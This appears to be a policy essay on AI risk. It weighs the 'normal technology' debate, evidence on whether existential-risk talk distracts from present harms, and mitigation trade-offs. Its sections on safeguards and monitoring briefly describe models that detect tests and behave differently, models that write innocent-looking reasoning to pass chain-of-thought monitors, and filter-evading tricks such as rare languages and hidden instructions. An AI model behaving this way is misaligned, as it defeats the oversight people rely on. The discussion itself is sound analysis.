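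In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) finds that the American economy fits the "normal" view well so far. In May 2026, growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and radiologists, whom many people had expected AI to replace, were growing in number and earning more. Thompson then asks what happens if the view is wrong. AI systems that build better AI systems would have no precedent among earlier technologies, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of reaching that point by 2028 at 60%.

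In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reply to Thompson's conclusion that AI's dangers justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from releasing some products. They accept that AI's slow spread through the economy does not protect against attackers, who don't have to reorganise a company before they do harm. But they doubt that restricting access would work for long. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the methods for building AI are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best. If restrictions gain a few months, they argue, governments should use that time to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids.

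Events since then have strengthened both arguments. In December, OpenAI models broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network, which an earlier model had never managed to do. Thompson worries about this kind of jump. The network had no active defenders, and many schools and hospitals have none at night, which worries Kapoor and Narayanan. They also admit that governments have been bad at resilience. Resilience requires laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with a single order.

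Another reply, the forum essay *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive slowly at first but says it does not follow that AI is like earlier technologies. The essay still holds that the policy conclusions may be right, for nearly the opposite reason: if a technology is abnormal, it is even more urgent not to slow down the defenders.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since refined their position. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* concedes that they should have been clearer about the role of resilience against diffuse harms as well as possible catastrophes. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a sharp break, such as AI that improves itself. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, described advanced AI as "transformative" and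 made resilience central to a wider set of defences, including alignment. This position is more cautious than the word "normal" suggests, but it leaves the main question open, because people who fear catastrophe mostly fear the kind of sharp break that Narayanan sets aside.

The remaining dispute is partly about the burden of proof. Price puts it on anyone who wants to dismiss a catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't do so on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The two rules conflict directly over a proposal to ban the release of a model, but rarely over proposals to fund research or repair hospital computers.

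Resilience also has a limit, because a society can't recover from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of the policies they favour, such as encouraging open models that anybody can download, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. That works if people notice the danger in time and can still reverse the policy's effects, but a developer can't recall an open model once thousands of people have copied it.

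## Whether attention to catastrophe crowds out present harms

The distraction hypothesis is that attention to existential risk from AI causes people or institutions to give less attention to present harms than they otherwise would.

Suppose a newspaper ran 10 articles on biased software in 2022 and 20 in 2024. Coverage doubled, but if the newspaper would have run 30 in 2024 without its stories about extinction, those stories still crowded out 10. Conversely, a fall from 20 articles to 10 wouldn't prove that stories about extinction were the cause, since the editor might have needed the space for an election.

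The hypothesis could be true at some levels and false at others:

- **Individuals.** People who hear about extinction worry less about scams, bias or lost jobs.
- **Research.** Scientists who would have studied present harms study future ones instead.
- **Funding.** Foundations, companies and governments pay for work on catastrophe with money that would have gone to present harms.
- **Lawmaking.** Officials spend time on rules against catastrophe that they would have spent on rules against present harms.

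It is more plausible that attention to catastrophe crowds out present harms in funding and lawmaking than in individual concern. A person can worry about both deepfakes and extinction, but a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings has less time for one if it spends more on the other. Unfortunately, the best experiments study individuals rather than institutions.

### The links in the argument

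Critics usually make the argument in interviews and opinion pieces, without spelling out each step. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it from such sources. Their version starts from four supposed effects of talk about existential risk:

1. Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
2. Technology executives dominate the public debate on AI policy and argue for regulating themselves.
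3. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. Politicians concentrate their proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, but for each effect, a critic has to show that it happens, that the talk causes it, and that present harms get less attention as a result.

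Investment passes only the first of these tests. Funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the previous year's figure. The recent release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this growth than fear of extinction, and investors' money can also pay for work on present harms. AI executives are prominent in the debate, but tobacco and energy executives also greatly influenced policy while mostly playing down risks.

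Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company's chief executive called them unacceptable and Google took the feature offline. That year, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The veto is now weaker evidence of politicians' priorities, because California has since imposed legal duties concerning catastrophic risk.

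Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. Their examples refute the extreme version, in which companies and politicians ignore present harms altogether, but don't rule out a partial effect. The researchers concede that some trade-offs are possible. For example, cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data may do a lot to reduce present harms but nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so he isn't neutral in this dispute, though that doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

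### What people worry about

The most direct test comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), a paper by two political scientists in Zurich. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

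The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms and a third about AI's benefits, while the control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how big the impact would be.

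As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction hypothesis were true of individuals, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
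|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant (second) | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline (second) | +0.11, not significant |

"Not significant" here means not significant after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and when that many are tested, a few will look true by chance.

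Five of the six changes are increases. The exception is a drop of 0.42 points in how much impact people expected from immediate harms. Its corrected p-value was 0.051, so close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 that it would be unwise to dismiss the drop on that ground alone. A better reason to doubt it is that the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. The published figures imply that the third result is hard to reconcile with a drop of more than about 0.2 points. The two experiments differed, since the second included Britons and had each person rate only one immediate harm, but even a simple average of their results is a drop of only about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale.

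The title's claim that these narratives "do not distract" is a little stronger than the results, since Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Their results are still enough to reject the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

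The experiments don't show what years of such news would do, because participants read five headlines once and answered immediately. Participants could also give every harm a nine, whereas voters and newspapers have to choose which harms to prioritize. The control group read nothing, so the researchers tested only the effect of adding news about extinction. In real life, a story about extinction may replace one about a welfare algorithm, so readers may never hear of the algorithm.

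The survey *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) did force people to choose, and its results point in a similar direction, although it didn't test for distraction. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

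The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want to mobilise the public to demand rules for AI. They also take extinction seriously, so they would probably have preferred a different result. The abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", which is a slight overstatement because it ranked fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

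If warnings of extinction move so few people, they probably don't displace much concern about jobs. The authors' strategy depends on concern about present harms, because they hope that people worried about their jobs and children will press for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk.

Trippenbach and colleagues also explain why public opinion may not show whether attention to catastrophe crowds out present harms. People rank AI low among the problems facing society, below war, climate change and unemployment. Officials and organised interests mostly decide policy on subjects the public doesn't rank highly. Warnings of catastrophe could therefore distract a few hundred officials from present harms even if no ordinary reader is distracted.

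### What researchers study

Two large studies have measured how separate research on AI's present harms is from research on its future dangers. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The 1,775 papers on "AI ethics" are all those from that field's two main conferences since 2018. AI safety has no comparable conferences, so the researchers gathered 1,780 papers from an earlier collection and from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual authors. The near-equal counts therefore don't measure the relative sizes of the two fields.

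A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the two fields. The integration score measures how far it combines the concerns of both. A paper that never mentions the other field scores 1 for engagement, and one that builds a joint method for both fields scores 4 for integration. The researchers counted 1 and 2 as low and 3 and 4 as high on each score, which gives four groups. They left out 19 papers whose full text they couldn't get.

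| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Low engagement** | Disengagement: 3,373 papers (95.4%) | Coexistence: 72 papers |
| **High engagement** | Confrontation: 32 papers | Bridging: 59 papers |

The 95.4% figure doesn't prove that the two camps refuse to speak to each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to deal with the tensions between the fields, but the scores can't show whether a paper's silence is deliberate. A paper on whether a hospital's triage software works equally well for women and men has no reason to discuss rogue AI, yet it counts as disengaged because it doesn't. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field, but in most sciences a typical paper doesn't mention most neighbouring subjects.

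The scoring is also less precise than the reported decimals imply. The researchers checked 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first put in the three small groups, and 100 of the rest. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their scores agreed with the model's at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons where the scores differed and changed their own when persuaded. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, so the higher figures are not an independent check. The sample of 100 could also have missed errors that matter. If the model had wrongly classed 2% of the papers outside the small groups as disengaged, about 67 papers would be misplaced, more than the whole bridging group, and a random sample of 100 would have about a one-in-eight chance of including none of them.

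These errors could change the small groups a lot, but they can't change the main result that few papers discuss the other field in any depth. Even fewer are openly hostile to it, about 1.5% of ethics papers and 0.3% of safety papers. Some of the ethics papers make the distraction argument, that a focus on future threats hides the harm present systems do.

AI ethics and AI safety overlap more in topic than how little they engage with each other suggests. Both fields worry that nobody can explain how models reach their decisions, that benchmarks don't measure what they claim to, that governance is inadequate, and that people will misuse AI. They often want different things from the same work. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that tells a rejected borrower what to change before applying again, while a safety researcher may want to see whether the model is hiding something from its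 operators. The fields overlap most directly in studying how to get AI to follow human values, where safety researchers have methods for training a model on people's preferences and ethics researchers ask whose preferences those should be.

Other concerns appear almost entirely in one field's papers. The ethics papers cover racial disparities, facial recognition, software that manages workers, and the lack of any way to appeal automated decisions. The safety papers cover catastrophic risks, hidden backdoors in models, AI that improves itself, and agents that collude. Some problems get little attention from either field. For example, only six of the papers that engage with or integrate the other field examine whether many AI systems that are each safe alone are also safe together.

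Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They selected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords and then a language model. They labelled a paper "safety" or "ethics" if all its keywords came from that field's list, and "mixed" otherwise. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field.

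The two communities overlap, since 51% of authors with at least two papers count as mixed. The study also reports that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields, which the researchers interpret as a sign that contact depends on very few people. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the field labels at random, so most of that concentration is a feature of AI research in general, where a few people write papers with many others. A more convincing sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were connected by five or fewer co-author links, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

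Both studies show that the fields are partly separate, but not that one shrank because the other grew. Separation could even protect research on present harms, because people who never worked on those harms can move into safety without reducing that research. Roytburg and Miller found slightly more pure ethics papers than pure safety papers, 2,959 to 2,874, so ethics research has not disappeared from these conferences. A study of crowding out would have to follow individual researchers to see whether those who had studied bias switched to catastrophe, and whether new students replaced them.

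### What governments write rules about

The map of AI governance documents that MIT researchers and CSET updated in April 2026 gives some idea of which risks lawmakers address. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the documents most often cover security flaws in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. They least often cover AI welfare, risks from interacting AI systems, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm. An earlier version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned that the language model that sorted the documents misapplied the "governance failure" category, so that category's high position is doubtful.

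Most of the documents are American, and most of those are federal, so the map is a poor guide to what the rest of the world regulates. It also includes many documents that are not in force. Of those that are legally binding in form, the MIT AI Risk Initiative counts only 43% as enacted and 46% as defunct.

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined the American part more closely in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, using 684 federal documents, including proposals, from January 2020 to January 2026. They counted how many documents mention each risk and how many cover it well, which usually takes at least a paragraph of specific measures. The table shows eight of the 24 risks.

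| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it well |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

AI that pursues its own goals is the central worry in most warnings of extinction, but it gets fewer than half as many mentions in federal policy documents as discrimination. It should rank near the top if fear of catastrophe had taken over federal policy. Dangerous capabilities get more mentions than discrimination, but almost the same number of documents cover each well. Privacy, a present harm, ranks above both. Supporters of the distraction hypothesis could cite the low rankings of jobs, the environment and concentrated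 power.

Another explanation from Hung and colleagues for the low numbers is that lawmakers already have legal categories for privacy and security, whereas the social and economic risks involve many parties who disagree about what is fair. The collection also leaves out general laws, so a low count doesn't prove that a harm is unregulated. For example, an employer whose software rejects older applicants may be breaking an age discrimination law that doesn't mention AI. The counts also give a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order.

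A different set of documents gives a different result. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored how 21 prominent laws, declarations and company policies address each risk, from 0 (no mention) to 3 (specific provisions with enforcement). Alignment and control had the highest average, 1.04, and economic risks the lowest, 0.30. Anthropic's safety policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control but 0.3 on economic risks.

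These are one person's scores, and Franklin chose the documents partly for their relevance to the most advanced AI, which favours the risks such AI raises. Still, the collection includes the texts that ministers and journalists are most likely to have heard of. Someone who reads only those will think that rule-makers care mostly about control, though reading hundreds of federal bills would give the impression that they care mostly about security and privacy.

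Franklin attributes the pattern to practical obstacles and company incentives rather than distraction. Companies already test their models for dangerous behaviour, so rules about such tests are easy to write. Protecting workers is harder because labour ministries, schools and welfare systems would need to act together. Companies also have little reason to write rules against their own market power. If this is right, economic risks would be neglected even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

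These counts record what a document covers, but not what its drafters dropped or why. They would therefore miss the most plausible institutional cases of crowding out, which are decisions to omit a topic, such as dropping the bias section from the 2026 International AI Safety Report and removing discrimination from the required list in the EU's code.

### Data that could settle the question

The hypothesis probably matters most for funding, which none of these studies measures. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list funding among their open questions. Swoboda and colleagues cite work from 2023 reporting that AI ethics organisations were still receiving money, but this evidence is second-hand and three years old, and it does not show whether the organisations would otherwise have received more. For example, a foundation might give $10 million a year to groups that fight algorithmic discrimination while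 its AI budget grows from $10 million to $50 million over four years, with the whole increase going to preventing catastrophe. The groups' funding would look steady. They would be missing out on $20 million a year if the foundation would otherwise have given them half the increase, but on nothing if the new money came from a donor who cares only about extinction.

To tell these cases apart, researchers would need a list of grants with dates, amounts and purposes, from before and after funders took up existential risk. They could then compare those funders with similar ones that didn't. If the first group's grants for present harms grew more slowly, that would be good evidence of distraction, especially if the gap appeared only after the change in priorities.

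The same approach could work for laws. Hung and colleagues' documents cover six years, so researchers could check whether bills on discrimination became rarer after May 2023, when leading scientists and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But ChatGPT had come out six months earlier, and the United States changed presidents in January 2025, so a simple before-and-after comparison would prove little. Comparing American states would be a better test. Legislators in some states spent much of a session on a bill about catastrophic risk, while other states had no such bill. Researchers could check whether the first group then passed fewer laws on hiring software or deepfakes than their earlier records would suggest.

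News coverage would be easier to study. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) describes a way to use a language model to sort the harms in news stories into the seven domains of MIT's taxonomy. It checks the model's sorting against 300 examples that people sorted by hand. With daily data, researchers could see whether coverage of discrimination falls in the weeks when extinction is in the headlines.

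Researchers could also run an experiment with officials, whom the surveys miss. They could ask legislative staff to divide a fixed number of hearing days among AI risks, after half had read a briefing with a chapter on catastrophe and half had read the same briefing without it. Unlike the people who rated headlines, the staff would have to take a day from one risk to give it to another. For the EU's code, an experiment may be unnecessary. If the drafters kept minutes from the weeks before March 2025, these should show whether anybody argued that discrimination had to make room for loss of control.

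## Choosing measures to reduce the risks

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 International AI Safety Report devotes about 50 pages to managing risks. It aims to inform policy, so it describes what developers and governments do, such as paying outsiders to report flaws, without recommending specific policies.

The World Internet Conference bases its advice on how fast a harm spreads and whether it can be reversed. It recommends a quick response to frequent, fast-spreading harms and long-term monitoring of harms that build up slowly. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release, setting limits in advance and having a way to shut the system down. A government must still decide how to divide its budget between measures against present harms and measures against catastrophe.

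### 831 measures in a database

The longest list comes from *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), by a team at MIT and the University of Queensland that overlaps with the one behind the AI Risk Repository. The team collected every measure against AI risk from 13 widely discussed documents dated 2023 to 2025 and sorted the measures into a draft taxonomy with four categories and 23 subcategories.

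| Category | Measures | Largest subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 (36%) | Testing and auditing 127, data governance 57, monitoring after release 50 |
| Governance and oversight | 248 (30%) | Risk management 125, board oversight 35, rules for safety decisions 31 |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 (21%) | Risk disclosure 44, documentation 37, incident reporting 30 |
| Technical and security | 101 (12%) | Safety engineering 38, security of models and infrastructure 32, content controls 22 |
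| Unclassified | 16 (2%) | Such as "avoiding hype" |

These counts are a poor guide to which measures matter. Two long documents, one from the US standards agency and one from the UK government, supply 373 of the 831 measures. Only nine measures concern alignment, and Saeri and colleagues leave open whether people neglect rarely listed measures or just seldom mention them. The researchers also didn't assess whether any of the measures works or what it costs.

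Most of the 13 documents are about what companies that build or use the most advanced AI can do, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that regulators, buyers and affected communities get less attention. For job losses, the closest subcategory is societal impact assessment, with 28 measures, but the list leaves out most of what governments do about unemployment, such as retraining workers.

### Assessing risk before release

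Developers usually start with threat modelling, working out step by step how a model could lead to harm. They then run standard tests (benchmarks) and hire "red teams" to attack the model and find its weaknesses. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for acting on the results. These plans, known as frontier AI safety frameworks, rely on "if-then" commitments. For example, a developer might promise to tighten security and monitor more closely if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon.

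The frameworks mainly address potential catastrophes. Bengio and colleagues compare 12 of them, and most cover weapons, cyberattacks and AI that acts or improves itself autonomously. Only Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks include discrimination, and none lists job losses.

The tests behind these commitments are unreliable for both kinds of harm. Some models detect when they are being tested and behave differently, which matters most for loss of control. Other failures appear only in ordinary use. In one study, researchers trained models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores barely changed, so the benchmarks alone would not have revealed the problem.

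It is also unclear how well companies keep their promises. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly. Unlike aviation regulators, the frameworks rarely set a numerical limit on risk, and outsiders have no established procedure for checking a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

### Safeguards in layers

Every safeguard fails sometimes, so developers combine several, an approach called defence in depth. They can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and add filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. For agents, they can add a "sandbox" that restricts what the agent can reach, or require a person to approve important actions.

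Suppose three safeguards each stop 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 5% of attacks use a trick that defeats all three at once, such as writing in a language that was rare in the training data, about 51 in 1,000 get through. The benefit of combining safeguards depends on whether they have different weaknesses.

Attackers still find such tricks. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. According to developers' own figures, attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads succeeded less often against models from August 2025 than against those from May 2024, but still fairly often. Human approval is also a weak layer because people often go along with biased recommendations, as they did in the hiring experiment with simulated AI advice.

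Bengio and colleagues note that these layers mainly help against accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about systemic risks. A filter can block a request for a pathogen recipe, but it can't detect that an ordinary request for a sales report has replaced a junior analyst's work. Filters are also poorly suited to catching discrimination, because they check one answer at a time and a single CV rejection usually looks reasonable until somebody compares it with many others.

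### Monitoring systems in use

After release, developers can watch for signs of misuse and close the accounts of people who plan crimes. They can also read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers, or check its internal activity for signs of deception. They can add watermarks, which are hidden patterns in text, images or sound, to track AI content once it leaves the system.

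These measures all have known weaknesses. A car thief can ask how to reach the ignition switch in one conversation and which wires to connect in another, and neither question looks criminal. If developers train a model to produce reasoning that passes a monitor, it may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while misbehaving. Watermarks can survive casual copying, but people can remove or forge them.

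Monitoring covers more present harms than the safety frameworks do, because scams, fake images and bad medical advice occur in ordinary use. It could also reveal discrimination if developers or employers compared results across groups. But Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how well safeguards and monitoring work across real-world uses, partly because developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

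### When anyone can download the model

Most of these protections weaken once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone can then run the model privately, remove its refusals and retrain it to help with crimes. The developer can't monitor how they use it, force them to install a fix, or take the copies back.

The most promising protection is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In one set of tests, filtering was ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added afterwards, though it can also remove useful knowledge. OpenAI used some techniques of this kind for the open models it released in August 2025, and reported that even versions retrained for harm stayed below its "high" capability threshold. Bengio and colleagues are still uncertain how well such protections work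 against real attackers.

Governments often judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing models. These additions accumulate, although the approach seems fair to each developer. If ten releases in a row each raise a risk by 5%, the total rise is 63%, even though each increase may look acceptable.

### Preparing society for failures

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which Bengio and colleagues divide into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering and adapting. A hospital can resist a cyberattack by requiring two forms of identification to log in. If attackers get in anyway, the hospital absorbs the attack by isolating the infected computers, recovers by restoring patients' records from offline backups, and adapts by reporting the attack so that other hospitals can prepare.

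The same sequence applies to job losses, which the other measures barely address. Governments can resist the shock by tracking which occupations are at risk, absorb it with unemployment insurance, help people recover through retraining, and adapt by making education available throughout working life.

Resilience as a whole therefore covers both present harms and catastrophes, but most individual measures don't cover both. Offline backups, for example, don't help an unemployed translator. Weak points elsewhere can also undo good preparation. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because staff couldn't get to work.

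Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on whether most of these measures work against AI risks, and they drew their examples from older threats. Funding is also uneven. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on resilience, while a UK government programme for safeguarding society offered grants totalling up to £4 million.

### What 76 experts preferred

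*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey completed by 76 of the 303 specialists invited. They rated how well 27 measures that developers could take would work against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction and similar dangers to public health, and harmful bias. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

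Eight measures did well on both questions. The table shows the lowest and highest share of experts, across the four risks, who agreed that each measure would be effective.

| Measure | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside review of how a company tests its models | 63–83% |
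| Outside audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Risk committees, internal auditors and similar structures | 59–79% |
| Limits set by a third party that force a halt | 51–78% |
| Filters on requests and answers | 51–84% |

Almost two-thirds of the experts picked outside audits for the combination of ten measures, making audits the most popular choice. The top measures are too close to rank with confidence. Even in a random sample of 76, a result of 70% would have a margin of error of about ten points, and this sample wasn't random. It included about 29 specialists in AI safety, 14 in discrimination and only six people from industry.

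The percentages show how many experts think a measure helps, but not how much it helps. All of them could agree on a measure that reduces a risk only slightly. Uuk and colleagues also warn that agreement doesn't mean support for adopting the measure, since they didn't ask about costs.

The experts rated each measure on the assumption that the law required it, companies carried it out properly and a capable regulator was in charge. This scenario is more specific than the "pragmatic mitigations" in the Delphi study, but it leaves out most of the problems that make real laws fail. At least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible. They had the most doubts about checking customers' identities, which 9% thought infeasible.

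For present harms, the experts' comments are more useful than the percentages. Some experts warned that outside audits may miss bias and slow-moving risks, and that emergency drills suit sudden crises better than gradual damage. The survey covers only measures for developers, so it doesn't address retraining workers. It also left out liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, though several experts suggested it. The experts answered in August 2024, before AI agents were widely used, and might now rate some measures differently.

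### Which measures serve both kinds of harm

In the table, a "direct" measure itself makes a harm less likely or less severe, while an "indirect" measure gives someone else information or a reason to act. No study has tested all the measures side by side, so the entries are based on how each one works.

| Measure | Discrimination | Lost work | Cyberattacks | Biological misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
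| Incident reporting | Indirect | Indirect, if layoffs count | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect |
| Outside audits | Indirect | Little | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect |
| Access for researchers | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect |
| Liability | Indirect | Little | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect |
| Bias audits with a duty to fix problems | Direct | Little | Little | Little | Little |
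| Wage support and retraining | Little | Direct | Little | Little | Little |
| Limits on dangerous capabilities | Little | Little | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Closed model weights | Little | Little | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Monitoring of users and agents | Indirect | Little | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Offline backups | Little | Little | Direct | Little | Direct, against some attacks |
| Screening of DNA orders | Little | Little | Little | Direct | Little |

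The four measures at the top do the most to unite people who worry about present harms and people who worry about catastrophe. All four are indirect, so how well each one works depends on the response to it.

**Incident reporting** can cover an agent that breaks into another company's computers as well as a chatbot that endangers a patient. It works less well for harm spread across many small incidents. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison that found neither California's frontier AI law nor the EU's AI Act has a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects three people at each of 1,000 employers, each employer may have nothing to report. Neither law requires companies to report near misses, which could be the only warning before a catastrophe.

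**Outside audits** can test whether a model is biased or gives help with weapons, but the two tests require different skills. Auditors will look for what the law tells them to, so if the law mentions only catastrophic risks, a company can pass its audit with a model that discriminates.

A single legal protection for good-faith research would improve **access for researchers** studying either present harms or catastrophic risks. Someone who tests a chatbot for racism or for dangerous chemistry may break the company's terms of use and lose their account.

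**Liability** gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm without telling them how. However, victims such as rejected job applicants may struggle to trace a harm to one company's decision. Liability is also too weak a deterrent for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion risks causing $10 trillion of damage, the last $9 trillion gives it no extra reason to be careful. Liability probably works best for harms that can be traced to a company and that the company could pay for, such as an AI agent shutting down a hospital.

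A measure that addresses only one kind of harm can be as useful as a broader one. Retraining may be the best help a government can give a young translator, and incident reporting can't replace it. Limits on dangerous capabilities, such as keeping certain virology papers out of the training data, directly address the weapons risk but don't stop a simple program from rejecting older applicants.

### Measures that make another risk worse

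Keeping a model's weights closed makes misuse harder, but it leaves more power with the few companies that can build such models. Open models let researchers find flaws without a company's permission and smaller groups adapt AI to languages that big developers neglect. They also let people keep sensitive data on their own computers, so a rule that closed every model would increase the risk to privacy as well as concentrate power.

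One compromise is to restrict open release only for models that tests show to be above some level of danger, with tests that include attempts to retrain the models for harm. When Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026, the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so such a limit may only delay the spread of a capability. Keeping weights closed also gives no protection if they are stolen, and data centres may not be able to keep out the most capable attackers.

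Monitoring conflicts with privacy more directly, because a system that looks for attackers has to read what everyone else writes. Suppose a chatbot has ten million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. A very good monitor that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of the other users would still flag about 10,000 innocent people, roughly 100 for every attacker. An employee may then read their conversations, some of which may be about their own illness or debts.

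Companies can reduce the damage, but not eliminate it, by letting software do the first check, deleting most records quickly and giving users a way to appeal. Strict enforcement may also lock out safety researchers, whose questions look much like an attacker's.

### A regulator that can afford two measures

Suppose a regulator has money for two of four measures that cost the same. Its staff score each measure from 0 to 10 on how much it would reduce present harms and, separately, the risk of catastrophe. The scores below are invented. Using the same scale for both already involves a judgement about how present harms compare with catastrophe.

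| Measure | Present harms | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Bias audits | 8 | 0 |
| Retraining | 6 | 0 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 1 | 8 |
| Incident reporting | 5 | 5 |

If the regulator cares only about present harms, it chooses bias audits and retraining. If it cares only about catastrophe, it chooses capability tests and incident reporting. Most officials care about both. If they give present harms 70% of the weight and catastrophe 30%, bias audits score 5.6 (0.7 × 8), incident reporting 5, retraining 4.2 and capability tests 3.1. They therefore choose bias audits and incident reporting. With equal weights, they choose incident reporting and capability tests.

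Incident reporting doesn't have the top score in either column, but it ranks first or second whenever catastrophe gets more than a sixth of the weight. So people who disagree strongly about priorities could still agree on it.

Now suppose nobody reads the reports companies file, so incident reporting deserves only a 3 for each kind of harm. With equal weights, the regulator should then buy capability tests and bias audits instead. Its choice changes because it has a new estimate of what works, even though its values are the same. No one has good data for that estimate, so disputes that seem to be about values may partly be about guesses at how well each measure works.

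### Who could carry the measures out

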